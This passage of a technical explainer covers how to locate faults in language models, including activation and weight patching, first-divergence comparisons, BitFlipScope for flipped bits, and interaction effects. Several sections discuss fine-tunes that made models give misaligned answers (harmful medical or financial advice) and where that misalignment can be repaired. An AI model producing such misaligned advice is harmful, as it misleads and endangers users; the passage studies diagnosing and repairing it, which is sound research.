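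Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern in four other models, from GPT-2 Medium to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, though the peak fell in different layers. This is good evidence about where these models process a subject's name, but much weaker evidence about faults, because the experiments corrupted the input with noise and left every weight intact. A flipped bit or a bad fine-tune might produce a sharper peak or none.

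### How the degraded run is made

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the results depend on the investigator's choices. They compared the noise used by Meng and colleagues with a simpler way of corrupting a prompt, swapping its key words for similar ones. For example, an investigator can change "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in" and test which clean activations restore "Paris".

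On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the peak in the middle MLP layers was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped words. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, swapping words gave peaks up to four times sharper than noise did. So we can't correct for the choice of method by assuming that noise always exaggerates the peak.

Results on a second task suggest the cause. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that attention heads called name movers copy a name to the output, while S-inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name. In clean runs, the name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", making "John" the correct answer, the name movers behaved normally with the two names reversed. When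 they added noise to the second "John" instead, the name movers gave 0.26 of their attention to the correct name and 0.21 to the other.

Restoring the S-inhibition heads gave a recovery score of 1.04 after swapping words and 0.49 after adding noise. Zhang and Nanda suggest that noise pushes the network into states that did not occur in training, so later heads no longer respond properly to a clean input. They describe this evidence as tentative and recommend swapping words wherever a suitable swap exists.

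Which components restoration identifies also depends on which words are changed, because it picks out components that handle whatever differs between the two runs. Changing the second "John" revealed one of the three name movers. Replacing the first "John" and "Mary" with unrelated names, while leaving the second "John" alone, revealed all three name movers but none of the S-inhibition heads.

An investigator who has a clean copy of a faulty network doesn't have to choose a way to degrade the run, because the fault already does so, and both networks can run on the same prompt. But a severe fault may cause the same problem as added noise. If the corrupted weights give later components inputs unlike any in training, restoring one clean activation may recover little of the correct output.

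Without a clean copy of the network, the investigator has to compare two prompts in the same faulty network, one it handles well and one it doesn't. The model fine-tuned on poisonous fish recipes gave misaligned answers when a user mentioned a fishing trip but not a road trip. Copying activations from the road-trip run into the fishing-trip run might well restore good answers. But the high-scoring components could simply be those that detect the topic of fish, which the original model presumably has too. Running the same fishing prompt through the original and fine-tuned models would better test what the fine-tune changed.

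### Which measure of quality to use

A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, or logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The investigator can measure the output's quality by the probability of the correct token or by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus that of a chosen wrong one. The two measures can give quite different recovery scores for the same restoration.

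If only two tokens are possible and the logit difference is Δ, the probability of the correct one is 1 / (1 + e^−Δ). A fault that moves the difference from 4 to −4 therefore lowers the probability of the correct token from 98.2% to 1.8%.

| Logit difference after restoration | Probability of correct token | Score by logit difference | Score by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 11.9% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
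| 0 | 50.0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.75 | 0.90 |

If the score is based on logit difference, a component that adds 2 to that difference always adds 0.25 to the score. If the score is based on probability, the same component adds 0.10 if it comes first and about 0.40 if it takes the difference from −2 to 0. Marking answers as right or wrong is even cruder, because a restoration that gets most of the way to the right answer scores 0 while a slightly larger one scores 1.

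Probability also cannot fall below zero, which can hide components that make the output worse. GPT-2 small has two heads that make the correct name less likely in the John and Mary task. In the runs with swapped names, the average probability of the correct name was only 0.03, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected when its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which here required a drop of at least 0.027. One of the two heads lowered the probability by 0.022, so they missed it. They found both heads when they measured the logit difference instead.

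They recommend the logit difference for this reason and because it is unaffected by components that raise the logits of all names equally. It requires a specific wrong answer for comparison. It can also improve because the wrong answer's logit has fallen, even if a third answer is now the most likely. An investigator can catch this by checking the two logits separately or by using KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for all tokens are from those in the clean run.

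### How large a component to restore

Meng and colleagues computed the MLP and attention scores in the causal tracing experiment by restoring ten layers at once. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer generally had a negligible effect. They took this as a sign that the model accumulates the information over several layers.

Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers together and compared the result with the sum of the layers' separate effects. With the original noise and probability measure, the peak for groups of three, five and ten layers was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum. They suggest that the layers may do something jointly that none can do alone, or that restoring them together may block degraded information that would otherwise enter between them. Either way, the score measures the effect of the whole group, so dividing it among the layers would be a mistake. They advise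 starting with single layers and moving to groups only if the separate effects are small.

Larger components also make high scores easier to get. Restoring the entire residual stream at a late layer, for every token, will recover the full output if the remaining layers are healthy, so a score of 1 there narrows the search very little. A score of 0.6 for a single head would be far more informative.

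These results come from healthy models with at most 6 billion parameters, and Zhang and Nanda tested only restoration, not damage.

### Restoring a part and damaging a part

The copying can also go the other way. The investigator runs the clean network, overwrites one component with its value from the degraded run, and measures how much of the output is lost. This is called noising, although it need not involve any random noise. A comparable score is

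damage score = (clean − damaged) / (clean − degraded)

Restoring a component's clean value without repairing anything else tests whether that value is enough to recover the output, whereas damaging the component in an otherwise healthy network tests whether the value is necessary for the clean output.

The results agree in the four-component network. Setting a or b to 0 in the clean run lowers y from 5 to 1, so A and B have damage scores of 1. Setting c to 0 leaves y at 5, and d has the same value in both runs, so C and D have scores of 0.

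Restoring a component and damaging it can give different scores when the output depends on two components together. Suppose a shop's chatbot quotes the right price only if one component carries the product and another carries the customer's country, and a fault has corrupted both. Restoring either one alone still gives a wrong price, so both recovery scores are 0. But damaging either one in the clean network makes the price wrong, so both damage scores are 1. An investigator who used only restoration would conclude that neither component mattered. When either of two components is enough by itself, the opposite can happen, with high recovery scores and low damage scores.

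Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, distinguish the effect of restoring a component from the effect of damaging it, and note that damaging is now the usual way to measure a component's importance. Restoration is closer to the practical problem of dealing with a fault, because the network is already degraded and the aim is to recover the output. Damaging is also useful because it shows whether the change in that component alone could have spoiled the output.

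Restoring either A or B recovers the whole output, so neither result justifies calling one component "the" cause. Joshi and colleagues regard testing in both directions as a practical step towards claiming necessity, but they point out that ruling out alternatives is a separate task.

### One failed run and an average over many

The score of 0.47 for layer 15 is an average over 1,000 facts, and some of those facts do not follow the average pattern. When GPT-2 XL recalled where Mitsubishi Electric is based, restoring the model's state at "Electric", the last word of the name, did not help, but restoring it at "Mitsubishi" did. For Windows Media Player, the decisive word was "Windows". An investigator who applied the average result to either prompt would have examined the wrong token.

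The best layer varies between facts, even at the last token of the name. When Meng and colleagues chose the most effective layer separately for each fact, the average probability rose to 19.5%, which corresponds to a recovery score of 0.60. Some of the gap between 0.47 and 0.60 reflects real differences between facts, and the rest is due to chance, because the best of 48 noisy results tends to look better than it is.

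An average recovery score of 0.3 could mean that a component recovers 30% of the quality in every failed run, or that it recovers all of it in three runs out of ten and none in the others. The second pattern would suggest that the system has more than one fault, or that one fault acts by different routes. The investigator can distinguish the two patterns only by looking at the score for each run.

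The way of averaging matters too. Suppose the probability of the correct answer in two cases is:

| | Clean | Degraded | Restored | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Case 2 | 52% | 50% | 46% | −2 |

The two cases together lost 82 points and the restoration recovered 36, which gives a score of 0.44. The mean of the two separate scores is −0.75, which makes the restoration look harmful. Case 2's score is so negative only because the fault hardly affected that case, which makes the denominator tiny. Adding up the gains and losses across cases before dividing avoids this problem, as does leaving out cases where the fault made little difference.

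Joshi and colleagues object to drawing counterfactual claims from patching, and their objection matters most for a single failed run. They leave open the question of when patching matches a true counterfactual in a transformer.

An investigator with a complete copy of a deterministic network can largely answer the objection, but only if the rerun reproduces the run that failed. The first step is to run the faulty copy and check whether its output matches the recorded output exactly. If the original system chose its tokens at random, the rerun has to use the same random numbers, or the investigator can compare probabilities instead. If the failure depended on a stale cache or on other requests on the server, a rerun on a different machine may give the correct answer, leaving no degraded run in which to restore an activation.

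Even when the rerun matches, the restored run shows only what the network would have produced if this component had output this value. That can differ from what the network would have produced if the component had been working properly. B was working properly in the failed run, and restoring b to 4 shows the effect of a value that a properly working B could not have produced from its input.

### What a high or low score supports

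A high recovery score means that, in the degraded runs tested, giving this component its clean activation was enough to restore the stated share of the lost quality, as measured by the chosen metric. The component is therefore not a bystander like C, whose value has no influence on the degraded output. The stated share is exact for a single reproduced run, but an average describes the tested prompts as a set, and extending it to other prompts requires evidence that they are similar.

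A low score means that restoring the component's clean activation was not enough by itself to improve the output, but the component may still be faulty or relevant. D, for example, would affect the output if its value changed. The two components in the price example each score 0 because the other remains corrupted. Restoring a single MLP layer in GPT-2 XL recovers almost nothing, but restoring ten together recovers about a third of the loss. Before dropping a low-scoring component, an investigator can check whether its activation differed between the clean and degraded runs, test it together with its neighbours, and damage it in the clean network to see whether the output changes.

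## Finding where the fault began

In the four-component network, restoring either A's or B's activation returns the output to 5, although only A has a faulty weight. The same ambiguity occurs in larger networks. Suppose the early part of a network affects the output only through one intermediate state s, so that s = f(x) and y = g(s). If a fault in f makes both s and y wrong, overwriting s with its clean value f(x) restores the clean output g(f(x)), wherever in f the fault lies.

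The recovery score for s therefore depends on whether g is healthy, and it gives no clue about which part of f is broken. A state like s is a repair site, meaning a place where an intervention brings the output back. One fault can have many repair sites. If block 5 of a transformer has a corrupted weight, the whole residual stream is a repair site at every point after block 5. An engineer who mistakes a repair site for the fault source might retrain block 20 while the flipped bit stays in block 5. (Whether the source is also the best place to make a repair is a separate question.)

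### Restoring weights instead of activations

Weight restoration breaks the tie between A and B. The investigator puts a component's clean weights back into the faulty network and lets every component, including the restored one, compute as usual.

| Component | Score with clean activation | Score with clean weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

A's clean weight corrects a and everything that depends on it. B's clean weight changes nothing, because B was doubling its input all along.

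A component whose weights are the same in both copies always scores 0, so the investigator can compare the weights first and restore only those that differ. A changed weight may be harmless, so the comparison alone can't locate the fault. If C's multiplier had also changed, from 3 to 7, the comparison would list both A and C. Restoring C's weight would leave y at 1, which would show that C did not cause the fault.

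Weight restoration requires a copy of the clean weights, whereas activation restoration can use a stored record of activations. Weight restoration also finds only faults in the weights. If the serving software corrupts the computation instead, every component scores 0. Multiple faults can also mask one another. If B's multiplier had also fallen to 0, restoring A's weight alone would leave b at 0 and the output at 1.

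### The first difference between two runs

An investigator can sometimes locate a change in a network without intervening, by running the deployed network and a trustworthy clean reference on the same input and comparing their activations. The computation must be deterministic. Block i computes hᵢ₊₁ = Fᵢ(hᵢ), so if hᵢ is identical in the two runs but hᵢ₊₁ differs, the two copies must be applying different Fᵢ. This means that the weights of block i or the code that runs it must differ.

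This first-divergence argument avoids the main weakness of correlational signals, because everything upstream of the first difference is identical, so a common upstream cause cannot explain it. In the small network, A's output is the first to differ, so the argument leads to A, the correct answer, whereas ranking components by size of change put C first.

However, the argument shows only that a block computes differently, and that difference may not make the output worse. Suppose a harmless update altered block 3 slightly and a flipped bit ruined block 9. The runs would first differ at block 3, but restoring that block's weights would not fix the output.

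The investigator also has to compare the runs at every token. Suppose a damaged neuron in block 5 is active only at the third token of a prompt. Block 5 then changes the stream only at that token, and attention in block 6 carries the change to the last token. An investigator who recorded only the last token would see the first difference at block 6, which is healthy. The earliest difference across many prompts is a safer guide than the earliest in one, because a damaged weight has no effect when its input is zero.

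Even two clean runs can differ slightly, because computers round the results of arithmetic and different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order. The investigator therefore needs to allow for small differences when comparing runs. If this tolerance is too wide, a small early fault will go unnoticed until a later, healthy block amplifies it.

After the first difference, later blocks receive different inputs and the argument no longer applies to them. *TTrace* (2025) describes a tool that avoids this problem when looking for bugs in programs that train a network across several devices. The tool overwrites the input of every module with matching values in a trusted version and in the suspect one, then compares the outputs module by module. This stops both errors and accumulated rounding differences from spreading between modules. To apply the same idea to a degraded language model,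 one would give each block its clean input and list every block whose output is wrong.

### A sweep through the residual stream

Activation restoration can locate a harmful fault if the investigator repeats it block by block. At the entry to block i, the investigator replaces the entire residual stream, at every token position, with the clean one. This removes the effects of any faults in the earlier blocks, so the output is the same as if the investigator had restored those blocks' weights. Block i and the later blocks still run with any faults they have. A score of 1 means that these blocks do no harm on this prompt.

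If the only fault is in block 9, the score is 0 at the entry to every block up to and including block 9, because the clean and degraded streams are still identical there. The score is 1 at the entry to every later block, so the jump from 0 to 1 shows that the fault is in block 9.

Now suppose blocks 5 and 9 are both faulty. The clean network answers 80% of a set of questions correctly, the network with both faults answers 20%, and a network with only the block 9 fault would answer 50%.

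| Clean stream restored at the entry to | Faults still acting | Accuracy | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any block from 1 to 5 | 5 and 9 | 20% | 0 |
| Any block from 6 to 9 | 9 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Block 10 or later | None | 80% | 1 |

The first difference between the runs is at block 5. The sweep locates the last harmful fault, at block 9, which is the last entry point where the score is below 1. In this example, the rise from 0 to 0.5 also shows that removing the effect of block 5's fault helps. But if block 9's fault alone brought accuracy down to 20%, the score would stay at 0 until block 10. The investigator would then have to restore block 9's weights and repeat the sweep to find out whether block 5's fault does any harm.

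If the stream were restored only at the last token, attention in later blocks would still read degraded values at the other tokens. The score could then stay below 1 even after the last fault, and the test would wrongly locate a fault in a healthy block.

The full sweep takes one restored run per block for each prompt. If the score never falls from one block to the next, the investigator can use binary search instead, which takes five runs for 32 blocks. Faults that partly cancel each other could make the score fall.

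### BitFlipScope

Karamat and colleagues designed BitFlipScope to find flipped bits with and without a clean reference. They flipped bits in blocks 3, 5, 9 and 12 of LLaMA 3.2 3B and in blocks 3, 9, 15 and 28 of LLaMA 3.1 8B.

With a clean reference, they turn the cosine similarity between the two copies after each block into a divergence:

d = 1 − cos(clean stream, faulty stream)

The procedure first compares clean runs with each other and sets a tolerance for rounding at the 99.9th percentile of their differences. The earliest block whose difference exceeds this tolerance is the first suspect. The procedure then compares the attention and MLP layers inside that block, and finally the weights of the layer that differs most. It found the fault in all eight blocks, in both attention and MLP weights.

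An investigator with clean weights could skip the activations and compare those weights directly with the faulty model's. Karamat and colleagues argue that reading and moving whole copies of a large model is often too slow, and that stored copies may also contain errors. In their example of a 16-block network, narrowing the search first cuts the number of comparisons from 1.88 billion to 16.8 million. An investigator could also avoid moving a second copy of the model by checking each weight matrix against a hash (a short fingerprint) recorded before the fault.

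To find further faults, Karamat and colleagues look for later blocks where the divergence jumps by much more than usual. When they flipped bits in blocks 5 and 9 of the 3B model, the similarity changed sharply at both. The evidence is weaker for block 9, because the first-divergence argument covers only block 5. Identifying block 9 as faulty requires assuming that healthy blocks pass a difference on smoothly, but a healthy block could amplify it abruptly, for instance if one of its attention heads switched to a different token. The guarantee they derive holds only if every fault causes a larger jump than any fluctuation from healthy blocks. Giving block 9 its clean input would show whether it is faulty.

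Without a clean reference, they scale what each block adds to the stream:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + αFᵢ(hᵢ)

Here Fᵢ is the block's whole contribution, and α is normally 1. The researchers tried eight values of α between 0.6 and 1.4 and measured the change in the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. Amplifying a faulty block (α above 1) raised the loss, and weakening it (α below 1) lowered the loss. Healthy blocks did not show this strong contrast.

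They add up the sizes of the loss changes to get a sensitivity score for each block, then measure how unusual it is:

z = (score − median score) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the blocks' scores from the median score. A block with z above 6 counts as faulty. The corrupted block had the highest score in all eight tests, and 64 exam questions were enough to rank it first in the 3B model. When two blocks were faulty, BitFlipScope found the one with the larger effect, set its contribution to zero, and found the other on the next pass.

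This method is an intervention, but it measures sensitivity rather than recovery towards a known clean state. Adding up the sizes of the changes also discards their direction, which is arguably more informative. A healthy block that the model depends on heavily could also score high, because weakening it would raise the loss.

To check for false alarms, Karamat and colleagues ran the method on a clean 3B model and found no block with z above 3, which is a stricter test than a threshold of 6. But they tested only one clean model and do not state how many runs the check included.

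They measured the damage and the repair with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

| Model | Before the fault | After the fault | Faulty block's contribution set to zero | Clean weights restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 61% | 3.2% | 51% | Full recovery |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 69% | 3.9% | 56% | Full recovery |

Setting the contribution to zero gives recovery scores of 0.83 and 0.80. These scores may overstate how well the repair worked. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the faulty models presumably scored far lower because they often failed to give a valid answer. With 25% as the baseline, the repair recovered about 72% and 70% of the loss.

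All of this evidence comes from a few severe faults. Karamat and colleagues tested four blocks in each model and chose bit flips with a large effect. A fault that lowered accuracy by two percentage points would produce a much weaker signal, and BitFlipScope might miss it.

### When fine-tuning has changed every layer

Fine-tuning often changes weights in every block. When it does, the runs differ from block 1 onwards, whether the fault began in block 1 or block 30, so the first-divergence test can't locate it.

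The small network shows what the other tests can still do. Suppose fine-tuning lowers A's weight from 1 to 0.5 and B's multiplier from 2 to 1. When x = 2, the output falls from 5 to 2.

| Restored | a | b | y | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A's activation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| B's activation | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| A's weight | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| B's weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
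| Both weights | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A differs first, although both weights contribute equally to the fault. B's activation scores 1 because it reflects both changes. Restoring either weight alone recovers a third of the loss. Recovering the last third requires restoring both, because the network multiplies them together.

A sweep through a fine-tuned transformer usually gives a gradual rise instead of a single jump. The investigator could credit each block with the rise that follows its restoration, but these shares depend on the order in which the blocks are restored. In the small network, if the investigator restores A's weight first, A gets a third of the credit and B gets two thirds. Restoring B's weight first reverses the shares.

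*Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps the hidden states of one layer at a time between a base model and a tuned version, and attributes the resulting change in output to that layer's activations. If those hidden states are the whole residual stream, they also contain the effects of every earlier layer, so a large change would be poor evidence that fine-tuning altered anything important in that layer's own weights.

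### Copying activations between model versions

Copying smaller components between versions can give more detail. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied why training on arithmetic made LLaMA-7B better at keeping track of objects. Each prompt listed the contents of seven boxes and ended with a phrase such as "Box F contains the". LLaMA-7B named the right object in 66% of 500 tests, while Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, each did so in 82%.

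A set of 72 attention heads reproduced LLaMA-7B's full accuracy when all other heads were held at their average outputs. The same 72 heads reproduced 89% of Goat-7B's accuracy and 88% of FLoat-7B's, so these fine-tuned models seemed to use largely the same mechanism, with some extra heads.

Prakash and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B and a fine-tuned version of it the same prompt, then copied the outputs of selected heads from the fine-tuned model into the original. They call this method cross-model activation patching. Copying the outputs of the "value fetcher" heads, which retrieve the object's name, raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass along the object's position also helped substantially. The method works only if the two models encode information in compatible ways, which these results suggest they did.

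Value fetchers are the last step in the chain, like B in the small network, so full recovery there is compatible with improvements at any earlier step. Prakash and colleagues are suitably cautious and only speculate that the gain comes from both the extra heads and better encoding in the shared ones.

For a harmful fine-tune, the investigator copies in the other direction, from the original model into the fine-tuned one. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) did this with three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. In each version, they replaced the outputs of five attention heads with those of the original model.

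| Fine-tune | Misaligned answers | Five chosen heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent, so the intervention did more than break the models. With only nine prompts and 16 answers to each, the exact rates are uncertain, but the chosen heads clearly outperformed random ones from the same layers. The fault can be repaired at these heads, but it may have begun elsewhere, because fine-tuning also changed the MLPs and an original head's output reflects everything the original model computed before it. Haseeb and Tahir say that the layer they used for tracing need not be where misalignment first arises.

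Investigators can also divide a run by token instead of by component. A language model's KV cache holds values computed for earlier tokens, which attention reads when the model writes the next one. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, swapped this cache between original and fine-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The original model never did so on its own, but it reached 4.8% when it used the fine-tuned model's cache throughout. Much of the effect came from a few tokens that were the same in every training example, including the last token of the prompt.

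By contrast, with most fine-tunes that taught a skill, such as extracting data into a fixed format, the original model did not acquire the skill from the cache. The method can therefore show whether a behaviour depends on how the model reads the prompt or on how it writes the answer. But it cannot show which of the fine-tuned weights matter, because those weights produced the cache.

### Moving weights between model versions

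In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address that problem by copying the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron from a model trained to follow instructions into the base model it was trained from. They keep the prompt the same. Their six tasks include writing entirely in capital letters and avoiding commas.

A single word rarely shows whether a model is following such an instruction, so they measure an internal state instead. They average the difference in the residual stream between prompts with and without the instruction, which gives a direction. F is the similarity between the stream at a chosen layer and this direction. The score for a component c is the average over prompts of

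[F(base with c's tuned weights) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

This is a recovery score that uses an internal measure instead of output quality, so any flaw in the chosen direction affects the score. Sun and colleagues checked that adding the direction to the base model's activations made the model follow the instruction more often, and they dropped tasks where this worked poorly.

Copying activations and copying weights identified different components. On the capital letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, the highest-scoring activations mostly came from attention heads in the middle layers, while the highest-scoring weights more often belonged to neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of the top heads sharply reduced performance, but copying their tuned weights into the base model recovered little of it. Copying in the tuned weights of the top early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues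 conclude that the early neurons probably hold much of what training added and that the heads gather and route the resulting signals.

To test this account, they traced back from each of the 20 top heads to the neurons whose weight changes best supported that head. On average, these neurons overlapped by about 35% with those that weight patching had found directly in the 3B model. The overlap was similar in the 8B and 13B models. This supports their account only moderately, because both lists favour neurons whose weights changed a lot and so would overlap somewhat even if the account were wrong.

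Copying the top 5% of components into the base model restored more of the ability when the components were chosen by weight patching than when they were chosen by activation patching. This result is less surprising because the test itself consisted of copying weights.

Testing every neuron separately took about 25 hours for the 3B model and 20 days for the 13B model on three graphics cards. Sun and colleagues therefore also estimate each score from gradients, multiplying each weight's change by how sensitive F is to that weight. This took under 30 seconds for either model. The estimate found 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the 3B model but only 49% in the 13B model, so they use it to shortlist neurons, which they then test exactly.

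Sun and colleagues' method could miss some faults. Several attention heads often share the weights that produce keys and values, so they copy only the weights specific to each head. A fault in the shared weights would not appear in any head's score. They also found that disabling a fairly small group of early neurons could make performance collapse, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. If a harmful fine-tune works the same way, the investigator would have to restore neurons in groups.

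Sun and colleagues added an ability to a base model. Someone investigating a harmful fine-tune would instead try to remove a behaviour by putting the original weights back into the tuned model. Sun and colleagues suggest diagnosis and targeted repair as future uses, but have not yet tested the method on a known fault.

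## When recovered output misleads

An investigator can perform a restoration correctly and still blame the wrong component or clear the faulty one, because the recovery score depends on the state of the rest of the network during the test. In a degraded run, much of that state may also be wrong.

### Two components that depend on each other

Suppose two components have the values b₁ and b₂, which are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the degraded run. The output might combine them in either of these ways:

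y = b₁ · b₂

y = min(1, b₁ + b₂)

The output needs both components with multiplication, as in the shop's chatbot, but either one is enough with the minimum. Both formulas give a clean output of 1 and a degraded output of 0.

| | Output needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Output after restoring b₁ in the degraded run | 0 | 1 |
| Output after damaging b₁ in the clean run | 0 | 1 |
| Recovery score | 0 | 1 |
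| Damage score | 1 | 0 |

The scores for b₂ are the same. When either component alone is enough for full recovery, an investigator who only restores components would credit each with 100% of it, for a total of 200%.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain the gap between the two scores with terms from the statistics of cause and effect. Write Y(rest, component) for the output when the rest of the network starts from its clean or degraded state and the component has its clean or degraded value. Then

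PIE = Y(degraded, clean) − Y(degraded, degraded)

NIE = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, degraded)

INT = NIE − PIE

Restoring a component measures its pure indirect effect (PIE), and damaging it measures its natural indirect effect (NIE). The interaction effect (INT) is the part of a component's measured effect that depends on the state of other components. The recovery score is the PIE divided by the total loss, and the damage score is the NIE divided by the total loss.

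INT is 1 − 0 = +1 when the output needs both components, and 0 − 1 = −1 when either is enough. A positive INT means that the component affects the output more when the rest of the network is healthy, and a negative INT means that it affects the output less.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues use "PIE" for the quantity that Judea Pearl originally defined in 2001 as the natural indirect effect (NIE). Two papers that both report an "NIE" may therefore describe opposite experiments, and a reader has to check which run received the copied activation.

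Interaction is hard to avoid in a transformer because the residual stream carries information around every component as well as through it. Later layers process the sum of the component's output and what bypasses it, usually nonlinearly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the size of INT is at most the product of three quantities: how much the component's output changes between the two runs, how much everything that bypasses it changes, and how sharply the later computation curves. INT is therefore zero if the later computation is linear over that range.

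### Rankings that depend on the direction of the test

The effects below are changes in the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one, measured on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small. Each of the 1,000 prompts was paired with a corrupted version in which other names replaced the originals and no name appeared twice.

| Head | Restoring it (PIE) | Interaction (INT) | Damaging it (NIE) |
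|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9, a name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L5H5, which helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L10H7, which favours the wrong name | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9) ranks first of the 144 heads by restoration and twelfth by damage. L5H5 ranks second by damage but only nineteenth by restoration, because its signal helps only when other heads are also handling a repeated name, and the corrupted prompt doesn't have one. An investigator who relied on restoration alone would probably have ruled out L5H5.

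The two rankings sometimes agree. Their rank correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task where the prompts differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used new names. With new names in GPT-2 medium, it fell to 0.15. In GPT-2 XL, it was 0.10 on a task about completing a range of years. By analogy, a fault that shifts activations only slightly should give similar rankings in both directions, while a severe fault may not.

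Restoring a group of components can make the output worse, even if the group helps when the rest of the network is intact. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with their values from the corrupted prompt lowered the logit difference by 3.68. Replacing only the outputs of the 26 heads that earlier researchers had identified as the circuit for the task (the set of components that carries it out) lowered it more, by 4.75. This happened because the effect of the other 118 heads depends on the circuit. While the circuit is intact, they help, and corrupting them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is corrupted, they push the output towards the wrong name, and corrupting them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08. Restoring those 118 heads after corrupting all 144 would therefore make the output worse.

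This also affects how far to trust methods tested only on artificial networks. Some benchmarks use transformers compiled directly from short programs, so the correct answer is known. In 99 of 129 such networks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component and input they tested. A localisation method could do well on these networks and still fail on a trained language model.

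### Faulty weights instead of changed prompts

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared two prompts in one healthy network. An investigator with a clean reference usually compares two networks on one prompt, so applying their results to faulty weights extends their work. Their definitions still apply, because they only require four outputs, but their result about linear computation does not.

The fine-tuned version of the small network shows why. In it, A's weight and B's multiplier are each half their clean values. Restoring a to 2 there raises the output from 2 to 3, a gain of 1. Lowering a to 1 in the clean network reduces the output from 5 to 3, a loss of 2. INT is therefore 1, even though everything after A is linear in both networks. The two effects differ because the restored activation passes through B's halved multiplier, while the lowered one passes through B's clean multiplier.

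An interaction effect in a faulty network can come from the normal nonlinearity of later layers or from another fault in those layers. The measured effect alone isn't enough to tell which. Restoring the later layers' weights and measuring again would help, because an interaction caused only by faults in those layers would disappear.

### Backups and self-repair

Some components do little until another one fails. The researchers who first mapped the John and Mary circuit found backup heads by disabling the name movers and looking for heads whose effect then grew. Vaidyanathan and colleagues repeated this with corrupted activations. Damaging head L10H2 hurt the answer by 0.05 in the intact network and by 0.31 once the three name movers were damaged. Head L11H2 went from hurting the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. But three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about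 the same effect whether or not the name movers were damaged, so a head's label is a poor guide to whether it will take over.

*The Hydra Effect* found a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter language model answering factual questions. For each layer, it measured how much the layer's own output added to the logit of the model's answer. It then replaced that output with outputs from 15 other prompts and measured how much the logit fell. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the layer's own contribution, even though later layers had also lost a useful input. In the examples shown, a later attention layer increased its contribution when an earlier one was disabled, and several MLP layers that normally lower the answer's logit lowered it less. The compensation was only partial. Dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random during training, can't explain it, because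 the model was trained without dropout.

Self-repair makes a fault look smaller than it is. In the small network with the compensating component E, the faulty weight lowers the output by 2 points instead of 4, and every recovery score is a fraction of that 2-point loss. If E had added 4 instead of 2, the output would have stayed at 5, leaving no loss to recover and no score to compute. The fault would have stayed hidden until a prompt came up on which E could not compensate for it.

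*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) distinguishes this kind of backup, which philosophers call preemption, from overdetermination. Its example of overdetermination is a bottle hit by two rocks at the same moment, either of which would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if one throw is removed, so a test that removes causes one at a time identifies neither rock as a cause. The equivalent in a network is two neurons feeding a third that is already near its maximum.

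When either of two components is enough to keep the output correct, restoring one at a time finds causes that damaging one at a time misses. The output fails only if both go wrong. Two independent faults in exactly those places would be unlikely, so a pair with high recovery scores and damage scores near zero is a reason to look for a single fault upstream of both.

It is unclear how common true overdetermination is. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that the effects of similar components usually add up, so each one has some measurable effect. L9H9 fits that description, because damaging it still hurts performance, though far less than restoring it helps.

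He also warns against chaining test results. If a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and so survives, it would be odd to say that the boulder saved the hiker's life. Likewise, if b = a and y = b − a, the output depends on b, and b depends on a, but y is 0 whatever a is. So if restoring one component makes a second recover, and the second affects the output, it doesn't follow that the first does too. The inference is safer if everything has to pass through the second component, as it does through the full residual stream.

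### Activations that no input produces

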